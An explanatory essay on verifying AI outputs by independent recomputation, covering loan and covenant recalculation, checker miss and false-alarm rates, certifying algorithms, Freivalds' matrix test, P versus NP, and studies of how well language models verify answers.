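# Independent recomputation as a check on AI outputs, and where it breaks down

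## What it means to check an answer by computing it again

To check a result by independent recomputation, a person or machine works out the same quantity again by a separate route and compares the two results before anyone relies on them. As Cook (2025) points out in *Automation and Validation*, an AI that is right 90% of the time can be very valuable if its users have a way to find the other 10%, and reading the output is a poor way to find it, since the wrong answers look as plausible as the right ones.

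Suppose an AI system reads a loan contract and reports that the borrower will pay $951.92 in interest. The contract lends $10,000 at 6% a year, and the borrower repays it in 36 equal monthly payments. A short program then takes the amount *P* = 10,000, the monthly rate *r* = 0.005 and the number of payments *n* = 36, and applies the standard formula:

monthly payment = *P* × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*)

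For a $10,000 loan at 6% a year, repaid monthly over three years, recomputation gives a monthly payment of about $304.22, total payments of $10,951.90, and interest of $951.90. The AI's interest figure is two cents higher because it rounded each payment to the nearest cent before adding them up. If the AI had calculated interest on the full $10,000 for all three years, it would have reported $1,800, and the comparison would have exposed the error.

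### The four parts of a check

The AI's figure is the proposal, the thing to be checked. A proposal can also be a program, a proof or a decision. The short program is the second path, and it is independent to the extent that it avoids the steps of the first and, ideally, its inputs and assumptions too. If the AI system extracts the amount, rate and term from the contract and passes them to the program, the program checks the arithmetic but not whether the AI read the contract correctly. If a clerk enters the three numbers from the paper contract instead, the check covers the reading as well.

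The remaining parts are a rule for comparing the two results and a procedure for when they differ. The checker is whatever applies the rule and accepts or rejects the proposal. It can be a program, a person or another model.

*FormaFin* (Hall and Eiers, 2026) applies this kind of check to real loan agreements, using three comparison rules. It covers loan covenants, the financial conditions that a borrower must keep meeting, such as debt of no more than three times yearly earnings. A small language model translates each covenant once into a logical formula. A solver, a program that can decide whether such a formula can hold, then uses the borrower's reported figures to work out whether the borrower complies, how far earnings could fall before a breach, and how much more the borrower could owe. Other language models read the same covenant and answer the same questions directly, and their answers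 are the proposals to be checked.

Hall and Eiers require an exact match for "comply" or "breach", but allow a tolerance of half a percentage point for the earnings cushion and 0.5% of current debt for the extra debt. They compare two formulas by logical equivalence, using a solver to search for any combination of figures, date and conditions on which the formulas give different results. If it finds none in the permitted range, the formulas agree everywhere in that range. This is much stricter than trying examples. Across three training runs, 397 formulas gave the right answer on every benchmark case, yet the solver proved that 50 of them differed from the reference formula, which the experiment treats as correct. Of those 50, 47 applied the covenant before its effective date, which no benchmark case tested.

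A comparison rule can be too strict or too loose. The answers "1/2" and "0.5" are equal, but a program that compares them character by character will treat them as different. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference answer but written differently. The audit also found a loose rule that accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more.

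How closely a recomputed number must match the original depends on what the number is for, and sometimes the law sets the tolerance. eCFR's *§ 1026.22 Determination of annual percentage rate*, a US federal regulation, treats the yearly rate that a lender discloses as accurate if it is within one eighth of a percentage point of the properly calculated rate, or one quarter for loans with irregular payments. The FFIEC, a council of US bank regulators, has built tolerances for such rates into the web calculator on its *Computational Tools* page.

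Some tasks, such as training a neural network, have no single right answer to compare with. *SciCheck* (2026) explains that two honest runs of the same procedure from different random starting values end with different but equally valid parameters. A mismatch therefore doesn't show that either run was faulty. The checker has to make a vaguer judgment about whether the result looks like one a genuine run would produce.

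When designing a check, it is easy to forget to decide what happens after a mismatch. A program can refuse to continue. When two formulas differ, Hall and Eiers send the covenant to an analyst with an example on which the formulas disagree. A checker may also lack the information to decide. For such cases, the Effective Altruism Forum essay *Stop asking large language models to verify large language…* argues for a separate verdict, "unresolved", so that missing evidence does not lead to acceptance.

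### Three questions that a check may answer

"Is it correct?" can mean at least three things.

The narrowest claim to check is that the stated computation was carried out, for example that this formula, applied to $10,000, 0.5% a month and 36 payments, gives $951.90. Walfish and Blumberg, in *Verifying computations without reexecuting them*, a survey of ways to trust results from rented computers, state this kind of claim as "this program, when executed on this input, produces that output". To test it, a checker needs the program, the input and the claimed output, but doesn't need to know what the program is for.

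A correctly executed computation can still give the wrong answer for the stated task, which here was to find the total interest under this particular contract. Some lenders charge interest on the original amount for the whole term, however much the borrower has already repaid. If this contract works that way, the right total is $1,800, and $951.90 comes from correctly applying the wrong formula. Conversely, an AI system that guessed $951.90 for an ordinary loan would be right without having computed anything.

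Finally, the stated task may have been the wrong one. A borrower choosing between two lenders needs the full cost of each loan. If one contract adds a $400 arrangement fee, a borrower who compares only total interest can choose the more expensive loan even when the interest is correct to the cent.

Engineers who simulate physical systems have long drawn a similar line. Roache (1998), following Boehm and Blottner, describes verification as "solving the equations right" and validation as "solving the right equations". Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, make the distinction for software that AI agents write. They separate the gap between a program and its specification (the statement of what a correct result must satisfy) from the gap between the specification and what people wanted. Checking against the specification can close only the first gap. They leave the second to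 human approval, because testing against a specification cannot reveal that the specification itself is wrong.

A recomputation can therefore succeed completely without showing that the underlying assumptions are realistic. Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026), in *Late but Valuable*, used a simulator to study how language models make timed decisions in automated laboratories. Separate code reproduced their estimates from the raw records and reran the recorded actions. They state that this confirms "the computations, not the physical realism of the simulator". Cook gives a starker example from work on drones. Engineers had formally verified some collision-avoidance software, but the guarantee held only for objects flying at exactly constant velocity and exactly the same altitude, conditions in which aircraft would hardly need the software.

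### Error rates, and how many accepted answers are wrong

A checker's miss rate *m* is the share of wrong proposals that it accepts, and its false alarm rate *f* is the share of right proposals that it rejects. The more common term "false positive" is ambiguous, because Gupta and Joshi use it for a wrong answer that a checker accepts, while *SciCheck* uses it for an honest training run that a checker rejects.

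Someone about to act on an accepted answer wants to know a different number, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It depends on both rates and also on *p*, the share of proposals that were wrong before the check. Take 1,000 proposals of which 10% are wrong, with a miss rate of 5% and a false alarm rate of 2%:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 5 | 95 | 100 |
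| Right proposals | 882 | 18 | 900 |
| All proposals | 887 | 113 | 1,000 |

The escape rate is the probability that a proposal is wrong and the checker accepts it all the same. It equals *p* × *m*, here 5 in 1,000 or 0.5%. The share of wrong answers among the accepted ones is slightly higher, because the checker has taken 113 proposals out of the pool:

share wrong among accepted = *pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)) = 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.882) ≈ 0.56%

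So the check has cut the error rate from 10% to a little over half a percent. It multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by *m* / (1 − *f*). Those odds were 100 to 900 before the check and are 5 to 882 after it. False alarms barely affect this factor as long as they are rare, but somebody has to spend time on the 18 right answers that were flagged.

The results in *FormaFin* can be used to test the formula. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a strong commercial model, got 3.0% of the covenant questions wrong. The solver-based checker missed 4.4% of those errors and rejected 5.7% of the right answers. From these rates, the formula predicts that 99.86% of the accepted answers are correct, and Hall and Eiers report 99.9%. Mistral-7B, a small open model, got 75.9% of the questions wrong. The checker missed 0.3% of those errors and rejected 5.3% of the right answers. The formula predicts 99.0%, which matches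 the reported figure. A good enough checker can make the accepted answers trustworthy even when the model is usually wrong, although in this case it rejected more than three quarters of the model's answers.

The formula is easy to misuse because a miss rate depends on both the checker and the source of the proposals. The same checker missed 0.3% of the errors made by the weaker model, Mistral-7B, and 4.4% of those made by the stronger one, Sonnet 5.5, because the few errors that a strong model still makes tend to be the hard ones. Applying the Mistral-7B miss rate to Sonnet 5.5 would have underestimated the share of wrong accepted answers by a factor of about fifteen. The exact size of the effect is uncertain, since Sonnet 5.5 made few errors and the 95% interval for the share caught runs from 87.5% to 100%. The reference answers were readings on which Sonnet 5.5 and another model agreed,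 which probably makes Sonnet 5.5 look more accurate than it is.

As the AI's proposed answers improve, false alarms also take up a larger share of the review work. About two thirds of the Sonnet 5.5 answers that the checker flagged were right. An analyst who finds nothing wrong two times out of three may start approving flagged answers without checking them.

Measured error rates vary widely between checkers. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, Gupta and Joshi cite a rule-based checker that accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones, and a language-model checker that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. If 10% of proposed answers were wrong, about 4.3% of those the language model accepted would be wrong. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested checking programs written by 19 language models. Depending on the model, the programs accepted 21% to 70%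 of valid solutions and rejected 79% to 96% of invalid ones.

Rule-based checkers can also miss many errors. In the simulation that the Effective Altruism Forum essay describes, a rule-based citation checker rejected none of about 48 genuine citations but passed 33 of 52 fabricated ones, so about 41% of the citations it accepted were fake.

### What agreement and disagreement prove

Suppose two paths are meant to answer the same question, and that question has one right answer. If the results differ by more than a sound comparison rule allows, at least one result is wrong, but the mismatch does not show which. A user who always sided with the recomputation would discard 18 right answers in the table above. Resolving the mismatch takes further evidence, such as another look at the contract. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the US audit standard on evidence, similarly requires auditors who find two sources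 of evidence inconsistent to do whatever work is needed to resolve the matter and to consider what it means for the rest of the audit.

Disagreement is still useful because it shows people which results to check. Hall and Eiers compared the formulas of two separately trained models on 143 covenants. The models agreed on 132, where their formulas answered 98.4% of questions correctly, and disagreed on 11, where accuracy was 38.4%.

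Agreement is harder to interpret because both paths may be right or both may have made the same mistake. It is evidence of a right answer only to the extent that the paths are unlikely to make the same mistake. A wrong proposal passes the check only if the second path reaches the same wrong answer. If the paths err independently, this is unlikely for an amount in dollars and cents. It is much more likely when the answer is either "comply" or "breach", because two paths that both get a yes-or-no question wrong must agree.

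Suppose instead that the AI system and the program both treat the loan as an ordinary one, but the contract charges interest on the original amount throughout. Both get about $951.90, but the right answer is $1,800. For errors of this kind, the miss rate is close to 100%, the factor *m* / (1 − *f*) is close to 1, and the agreement gives the user almost no new information. Rovai (2026), in *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent*, reports a real case from a comparison of satellite catalogues, in which two technically different programs both counted 932 because they relied on the same misreading of the source's codes. The best later estimate was 220. More checkers do not necessarily help. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found that at least six of eight language-model judges accepted a third of 11,015 wrong mathematics answers.

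In *FormaFin*, the two formulas agreed on 132 covenants, but the solver could prove them equivalent to the reference for only 113. The other 19 differed from the reference, mostly at dates on or before the day a limit took effect. Both models had started from the same first stage of training. When Hall and Eiers paired models from different families, the pairs agreed on fewer covenants, 78% to 79%, but answered 99.9% to 100% of the questions on those covenants correctly. Pairing models with less shared training therefore gave the analyst more work but also more reason to trust a match.

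When two computations agree, the practical question is therefore which errors they could share. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026), a study of ways to improve language models' answers, handles this well. Its researchers wrote a second program to recompute their results from the stored records, and all 96 comparisons matched. They note that both programs use the same grading module and the same records. The match rules out a mistake in how the analysis added up the results, which they had already made twice, but it would not reveal a mistake in the grading or the records.

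### Kinds of second path

The main kinds differ in what they share with the first path and in what they cost:

- a test of a certificate, meaning extra information that comes with an answer and makes it quick to check
- a fixed calculation, like the loan program
- a rerun of the same model on the same input
- a separately written program for the same task
- another language model that judges the proposal
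- a proof checker, which tests every step of a formal proof
- a debate in which strong models argue before a weaker judge

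## Which tasks are cheaper to check than to solve

A second path is most useful when it takes much less work than the first. The loan program in the previous section had to recalculate the interest from scratch, which was easy because the calculation is short. Some other tasks take an enormous amount of work to solve but very little to check, often because the answer comes with a certificate. With a certificate, a user can trust the answer without trusting the AI system that produced it.

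### Three answers and their certificates

Suppose an AI system proposes that 8,633 = 89 × 97. A person looking for these factors by dividing by each prime in turn would try 23 primes without success before reaching 89. Checking the proposed factors takes one multiplication and requires no other information from the AI system.

The same check works for numbers that almost nobody could factor. RSA-896 is a 270-digit product of two large primes that the company RSA published as a challenge to measure how hard factoring is. On September 19, 2026, Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, factored it using existing software that Anthropic's model Claude had helped adapt for graphics processors. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) gives the running time as ten days and the total computation as about 30 GPU-years, which implies roughly 1,100 processors running at once. *RSA-896* (Weis,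 2026) lists the number and its two 135-digit factors. Multiplying them by the school method takes about 18,000 single-digit multiplications, which a laptop finishes in a fraction of a millisecond. A reader can check the last three digits by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, and 919 × 489 = 449,391, so the product must end in 391, as RSA-896 does.

Multiplying the factors has nothing in common with searching for them except the number being factored, so a bug in the search software could have stopped Weis from finding the factors but could not make two wrong factors multiply to the right number. The multiplication doesn't show that the factors are prime, but separate tests can check that quickly.

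The gap between finding factors and checking them also widens as the numbers grow. The anonymous website *Is RSA broken?* (2026) extrapolates that RSA-2048, a 617-digit number of the size used in real encryption, would be about 35 billion times harder to factor than RSA-896 with the best public method. Checking its factors would take about five times as many digit multiplications as checking those of RSA-896.

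With a greatest common divisor, the answer needs some help. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), in *Certifying Algorithms*, use this as a teaching example. Suppose a program reports that the largest whole number dividing both 391 and 299 is 23. Since 391 = 17 × 23 and 299 = 13 × 23, it is certainly a common divisor, but there might be a larger one. Euclid's algorithm finds the answer by repeated division with remainder:

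391 = 1 × 299 + 92

299 = 3 × 92 + 23

92 = 4 × 23 + 0

The last remainder before zero is 23. Working backwards through the same lines gives 23 = 299 − 3 × 92 = 4 × 299 − 3 × 391. The coefficients 4 and −3 are the certificate. Any common divisor of 299 and 391 must also divide 4 × 299 − 3 × 391, which is 23, so it can't be larger than 23.

A faulty program that returned 1 as the greatest common divisor of 391 and 299 would pass the divisibility test, because 1 divides every integer. But it could not supply integer coefficients that combine the two numbers to give 1, because every such combination is a multiple of 23. The check saves little time here, since Euclid's algorithm is already fast. It is useful because it doesn't depend on the algorithm's steps, so it catches any wrong answer they produce.

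A bare answer is least useful for yes-or-no questions, because two computations that both get the answer wrong must agree. Suppose a wedding planner has two tables and a list of pairs of guests who have quarrelled, and wants to know whether everyone can be seated so that no such pair shares a table. Mathematicians draw the guests as points and the quarrels as lines between them. They call this graph bipartite if the points can be coloured with two colours so that every line joins points of different colours.

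If the guests can be split between two tables so that no two who have quarrelled sit together, the certificate is the seating plan, and the checker goes through the list of quarrels once. If they can't, the certificate is a ring with an odd number of guests, each of whom has quarrelled with the next. Suppose Ann has quarrelled with Ben, Ben with Carla, Carla with Dev, Dev with Eva, and Eva with Ann. If Ann sits at table 1, Ben must sit at table 2, Carla at 1, Dev at 2, and Eva at 1, the same table as Ann. There are about 6 × 10²⁹ ways to divide 100 guests between two tables, and this ring of five rules out all of them.

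A program can produce either certificate with little extra work. It seats one guest at table 1, puts everyone that guest has quarrelled with at table 2, puts their opponents at table 1, and so on, recording which guest determined each seat. If some guests have no chain of quarrels to the others, it starts again with one of them. If two people who have quarrelled end up at the same table, the program traces both back to the starting guest. The two chains both have an even number of links or both have an odd number, so joining them with the quarrel makes a closed chain of odd length. The planner only needs to see why this ring makes the seating impossible, not to know the theorem that every impossible seating contains one.

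### Certifying algorithms and program checkers

McConnell and colleagues define a certifying algorithm as one that takes an input *x* and returns both an answer *y* and a witness *w*, which they also call a certificate. A checker accepts the three only if *w* proves that *y* is correct for *x*. They add that the checker must be simple and that the user must be able to understand easily why the witness proves the answer.

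The idea became a design rule after a bug in LEDA, a widely used software library. In 1991, LEDA gained a program for deciding whether a graph is planar, meaning that it can be drawn on paper without any lines crossing. The program followed an algorithm with a sound proof of correctness. In 1993, a researcher sent two of the library's developers, Mehlhorn and Näher, a graph that the program had reported as non-planar, along with a drawing of it without crossings. They needed some days to find the bug. When the program reported that a graph was planar, it supplied a drawing-like layout that a user could check, but when it reported that a graph was non-planar, it returned only "no".

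The repair made the program also point out one of two small patterns in any graph it rejects. The patterns are five points that are all connected to each other, and three points that are each connected to the same three others. Nobody can draw either pattern without lines crossing, even with extra points added along the lines. The first version that did this was much slower than the faulty program on large graphs, because its running time grew with the square of the graph's size. Mehlhorn and Näher later developed a version whose running time grew only in proportion to the graph's size.

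A checker may reject because the answer is wrong or because only the witness is, so a faulty witness can cause a false alarm. If a correct checker accepts, the answer is right, even if the program that found it is badly written. The remaining risk is an error in the checker itself. Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues (2011), in *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms*, describe a published checker with a missing test. It was meant to confirm that a dating service had arranged as many dates as possible, with no client on more than one, but it never tested whether a client appeared twice, so it could have accepted a list that double-booked someone. Alkassar and colleagues wrote a corrected checker, about a page of code, and formally proved that it works. Proving the same for the program that finds the dates would have been far harder.

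McConnell and colleagues count more than 100 certifying algorithms, including ones for most of the problems in an introductory algorithms course. They also prove that any deterministic program can be made to certify its answers, in a weak sense, without slowing down by more than a constant factor. But the construction requires a formal proof that the program is correct, which is usually missing.

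Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan designed programs that check other programs without needing a witness. Such a checker tests an unmodified program by running it on further inputs and seeing whether the results are consistent. Suppose a program that decides whether two graphs are the same apart from the names of their points reports that graphs *G* and *H* are different. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose one of them, shuffles the names of its points, and runs the program to see whether it reports that the shuffled graph matches *G*. If *G* and *H* really are different, a correct program always gives the answer that fits the coin toss. If they are the same, the shuffled graph contains no information about the toss, so the program's answer can fit it only by chance. The probability of that happening 20 times in a row is about one in a million. Interactive proofs, in which a weak checker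 questions a much stronger prover, use the same technique.

### Freivalds' test for a matrix product

Random choices can also replace a certificate when the task is to multiply two large tables of numbers, or matrices, which is most of the arithmetic inside a neural network. Suppose someone supplies three *n* × *n* matrices and says that *AB* = *C*. Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to test this in 1977 without computing *AB*:

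1. Pick a column *r* of *n* entries, each 0 or 1 by the toss of a fair coin.
2. Multiply *B* by *r*, then multiply *A* by the result. This gives *A*(*Br*).
3. Multiply *C* by *r*.
4. Reject *C* if the two columns differ anywhere. Otherwise accept it for this round.

The test saves work by multiplying *B* by *r* first, then *A* by the result. Each step multiplies a matrix by a single column, which takes *n*² multiplications, while the schoolbook method for multiplying two matrices takes *n*³. If *C* = *AB*, then *A*(*Br*) = (*AB*)*r* = *Cr* for every *r*, so the test never rejects a correct product.

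For example, let *A* have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *B* have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the proposed *C* has 51 in place of 50. With *r* = (0, 1), *Br* is (6, 8) and *A*(*Br*) is (22, 50), while *Cr* is (22, 51), so the test catches the error. With *r* = (1, 0), both sides are (19, 43), so the test misses it. Of the four possible choices of *r*, only (0, 1) and (1, 1) expose the error.

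The test accepts any wrong product with probability at most 1/2. Let *D* = *AB* − *C*. If *C* is wrong, *D* has a nonzero entry *d*, say in row *i* and column *j*. The test accepts only if every entry of *Dr* is zero. Entry *i* of *Dr* equals *d* × *rⱼ* + *s*, where *s* is the sum of the terms from the other entries of *r*. Whatever those other entries are, entry *i* is *s* if *rⱼ* = 0 and *s* + *d* if *rⱼ* = 1. These two values differ, so at most one of them is zero. Since *rⱼ* is set by a fair coin toss, entry *i* is zero with probability at most 1/2.

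Repeating the test with fresh columns multiplies these probabilities. A wrong product has at most a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of passing all 20 rounds. For *n* = 10,000, schoolbook multiplication takes 10¹² multiplications. One round of the test takes about 3 × 10⁸, and 20 rounds take about 6 × 10⁹, or 0.6% as many as schoolbook multiplication.

Schoolbook multiplication is not the fastest method, however. As Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, OpenAI released a proof in November 2026 that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, where decades of earlier work had reached about 2.37. The best possible method therefore needs about *n*^2.25 operations for very large matrices. Since a check needs only about *n*², it stays cheaper than recomputing as the matrices grow, but the advantage is much smaller. At *n* = 10,000, *n*^2.25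 is 10⁹. If constant factors are ignored, that is only about three times the cost of one round and less than the cost of 20. (In practice the constant factors of very fast methods tend to be large.)

Choosing each entry of *r* at random from the whole numbers 0 to 1,048,575, instead of from 0 and 1, restores the margin. The argument above still holds, and at most one of those values for *rⱼ* can make the sum zero, so a single round gives the same protection as 20 did before.

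Soundness means that a checker never accepts a wrong answer, or does so only with a stated small probability. Freivalds' test is sound, so its miss rate has an upper bound that holds for every wrong product, regardless of its source. An ordinary measured miss rate has no such guarantee and can change from one model's answers to another's, as it did in the loan-covenant experiment by Hall and Eiers.

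This guarantee holds only if whoever supplies *C* cannot predict *r* and the arithmetic is exact. Anyone who knew that *r* would be (1, 0) could put anything in the second column of *C* without failing the check. Computers usually round, so the two sides can differ slightly even when the product is correct, and a tolerance that allows for this can also hide small errors.

### P versus NP, and how far the argument goes

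Computer scientists formalize the question of whether checking is easier than solving in general as whether P equals NP. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that some program can answer in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps stays below a fixed power of the input's length, such as *n*³. NP is the class of questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. Everything in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the certificate and solve the problem itself. If the two classes differ, as most experts believe, some answers are quick to check but not always quick to find. An AI system could do the long search for such an answer, and people could quickly check the result.

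Nobody has proved that P and NP differ. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture that the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is a standard NP problem that involves setting true-or-false variables to satisfy many conditions, each on three of the variables. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* that the refutation does not show that P equals NP. The result also has no practical use yet. Voss (2026) reports in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* that Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only above 10^10000 variables.

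On November 23 the same two companies each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP about how many additions and multiplications certain formulas need. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) reports lowering his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the October result and raising it to 96% after this one. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, quotes an Oxford researcher who thinks the P versus NP question still needs new mathematical methods.

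Some people think the way mathematics works supports P ≠ NP. 新智元's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model proved that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist, a number theory problem that people had failed to solve for decades. The first proof was eight pages long, and mathematicians soon cut it to five, which an expert can check in a few hours. The number theorist Jared Duker Lichtman took the existence of such proofs as a strong hint that P ≠ NP. The hint is weak, because the decades of failure show how hard the proof was for people to find, and a machine then found it. We also can't learn much from one theorem about how the work grows with the size of a problem.

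Even if P ≠ NP, the argument covers only the worst cases of some problems as they grow, so it doesn't settle whether a particular task is easier to check than to do. Also, for a problem in NP, only "yes" answers are guaranteed to have a short certificate. Suppose a driver must visit 20 towns and return home, and an AI system proposes a round trip of 980 km. Adding up the 20 distances confirms that a trip of under 1,000 km exists, but not that 980 km is the shortest possible. There are about 6 × 10¹⁶ different round trips, and no known kind of short certificate can rule out a better one on every map. Software can sometimes prove that a trip is the shortest on a particular map, but the proof may be very long.

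A claim that no better solution exists is sometimes easy to check. For the shortest route between two towns, McConnell and colleagues give a certificate that labels every town with its distance from the start. The checker confirms that the start is labelled 0, that no road leads to a town whose label is higher by more than the road's length, and that every other town has a road arriving from a town whose label is lower by exactly the road's length. Labels therefore rise along a route by no more than the distance travelled, so no route to a town is shorter than its label. The dating service problem has a certificate too. In an example from Alkassar and colleagues, every possible date either involves one of four particular clients or is between two members of one group of three. The four can go on at most four dates and the group can add at most one more, so a list of five dates is the best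 possible.

### Many right answers and no quick test

All of these checks start from an exact statement of what counts as correct. No such statement exists for a request to explain why a bridge failed, and thousands of differently worded explanations could be right. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) describes grading as deciding whether a response belongs to the set of correct answers, but for most questions of interest nobody can list that set efficiently.

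A reference answer makes grading much easier. In one test, DeepSeek v3 graded another model's responses to mathematics problems, and its agreement with a rule-based grader was measured on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. It scored 0.72 without the reference answer and 0.98 when it only had to decide whether the response matched the reference. A model with about 1/400 as many parameters scored 0.97 on the matching task. But a reference answer exists only if somebody has already solved the problem, so this helps with exams and benchmarks much more than with new work.

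Matching an answer against a reference can also be worse than checking the answer directly. If the task is to draw any graph that contains a ring, a checker can look for a ring. Comparing the drawing with one reference graph would reject many correct answers.

### What experiments on language models have found

Researchers often say that language models verify better than they generate. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes three gaps between verifying and generating. The first is computational, as in the P versus NP argument. The second is factual, as when someone recognises a name they could not recall. The third is aesthetic, as when a reader can tell good prose from bad but cannot write good prose. Evidence for one of these gaps is not evidence for the others.

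In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied the computational gap on hard mathematics. They gave 80 recent olympiad-level problems to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and kept 200 of the solutions. Human experts spent more than 500 hours grading the 1,860 steps in these solutions. They marked a step wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked enough justification or relied on an earlier mistake, and by this standard 42% were wrong. Then 29 models graded the same steps.

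GPT-5 did best, with a miss rate and a false alarm rate that averaged 13.5%. Weak models failed by accepting nearly everything. Judging by its two summary scores, GPT-4.1 accepted about 98% of the right steps and 86% of the wrong ones. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only a single input, and a fairly strong open model approved the step. These models are from 2025, and current ones would probably do better. Still, the models that were worst at catching errors were roughly the ones that were worst at solving such problems, so checking solutions may require some ability to solve them.

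Pandit and colleagues also had the three models that wrote the solutions grade their own work. For nearly every problem, a model graded a higher share of steps correctly than it had got right, and they conclude that verifying tends to be easier than solving. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because a model that approved every step would agree with the experts on exactly the steps that were right, making its two shares equal without any checking. A higher grading score shows only that the model rejected more wrong steps than right ones.

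For facts, the gap between checking and producing an answer depends on how much a model has trained on them. Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight open models on paraphrases of them. During training, they asked each model to name the cure and to say whether a given cure was right. The models learned to verify a fact before they could produce it. The gap usually closed with enough training, but reopened when the models then trained on unrelated facts.

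Commercial models showed the same three regimes on real data from 2002 to 2024. A model can neither produce nor verify a fact it has had very little exposure to, such as old lottery numbers. With more exposure, it can verify the fact but not reliably produce it. With plenty, as for recent stock prices, it can do both. GPT 5.4 gave the correct final score for about half of the basketball games from around 2013. It accepted the correct score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. Guessing would get half of the yes-or-no questions right and almost none of the scores, so the raw percentages exaggerate how much better the model is at checking scores than at producing them.

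Davidson and colleagues also retrained the open models on a new answer to an old question. The models then gave the new answer, but they accepted both the new and the old one as correct. A model like this could approve an outdated claim in a document even though it would no longer make that claim itself. A factorization can be checked by multiplying the factors, but a model asked to confirm a fact has no such separate method and still relies on what it learned in training.

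### Four types of task

A task's place in the table below can depend on what the user asks for. Checking a "no" from the LEDA program was about as hard as working out the answer again, until the program began to supply a forbidden pattern with each "no". Asking an AI system for a witness along with its answer can also make the answer easier to check.

| Type of task | Examples | What a check can establish |
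|---|---|---|
| Exact cheap check | Factors of a large number; a seating plan or an odd ring; the shortest route between two towns, with distance labels; a matrix product | The answer is right, or for the matrix product, wrong only with a stated small probability |
| Partial cheap check | A round trip said to be the shortest; a program that comes with a few test cases | The trip has the stated length, or the program works on those cases; a shorter trip or an untested bug may remain |
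| Check as costly as solving | The total of a long column of figures; a count of matching records; a bare "no" after an exhaustive search | The answer is right, if the second run is sound, but at about the full price of the first |
| No available check | A forecast for 2040; the literary quality of a poem; a past event that left no record | Nothing conclusive at the time, though people can compare opinions |

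## Recalculation by fixed rules in business, audit and banking

Adding up a long column of figures takes as much work the second time as the first. For a computer that work costs almost nothing, however, and many calculations in business are of this kind: totals, taxes, interest, balances and credit limits. Designers of AI systems for finance therefore often let a language model do the reading and have ordinary code do the arithmetic again:

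1. The model reads a document and extracts the figures, or proposes a decision that depends on them.
2. Code that somebody wrote in advance recomputes the totals, taxes, limits or balances.
3. The code compares its results with the proposal, within a set tolerance.
4. Cases that match go through, and a person looks at the rest.

Some systems divide the work differently. In *CIFQA* (2026), a system for answering financial questions, the model does no arithmetic. It works out what the user is asking, and fixed programs look up the rate, count the days and calculate the interest or tax. In *LAVA* (2026), a system for auditing financial documents, the model writes a formula for each numerical rule, a Python interpreter runs it, and a second language model reviews the formula. This covers rules that nobody programmed in advance, but its reliability depends on the models that write and review the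 formula.

### A loan schedule with two errors

Suppose a company borrows $120,000 at 6.5% a year. At the end of each of the next four years it repays $30,000 and pays interest on what it owed during that year. An AI system reads the contract and prepares the interest schedule for the company's accounts.

| Year | Amount owed | Interest at 6.5% (the contract) | Interest at 5.5% (misread) |
|---|---|---|---|
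| 1 | $120,000 | $7,800 | $6,600 |
| 2 | $90,000 | $5,850 | $4,950 |
| 3 | $60,000 | $3,900 | $3,300 |
| 4 | $30,000 | $1,950 | $1,650 |
| Total | | $19,500 | $16,500 |

If the AI system gets the four yearly amounts right but reports a total of $18,500, the code adds them up, gets $19,500 and sends the schedule to a person.

Now suppose the AI system misreads the rate as 5.5% and passes that rate to the code. The code works out the last column and gets $16,500, which matches the AI system's figure, and the company understates its interest by $3,000. Better code would not catch the error, because both calculations use the same wrong rate.

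*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes a checker that searches the source document for the extracted value. If an interest rate was misread as 5.5% and "5.5%" appears nowhere in the contract, the search fails and exposes the misreading. If the contract charges a 5.5% fee for early repayment, a plain search finds that number and misses the error, so the checker also looks for the value beside its expected label, such as "interest rate". The checker can still miss an error that arose when software converted a scanned page to text, if it searches that same text.

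The code can also catch misreadings when a document contains the same information twice. On an invoice, each quantity times its price should equal the line amount, the line amounts should add up to the subtotal, and the subtotal plus tax should equal the total. A misread digit usually makes one of these checks fail. If the loan contract had stated the total interest, $19,500, the code would have caught the misread rate too.

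In *Information Extraction From Fiscal Documents Using LLMs*, Aggarwal, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to turn seven volumes of budget documents from the Indian state of Karnataka, totaling 1,054 pages, into a database. They had no correct version to compare it with, so they checked the extracted figures against the totals that the budget prints at each level. Of 2,311 comparisons, 1,952 (84%) matched, and the software listed the page and row of each failure.

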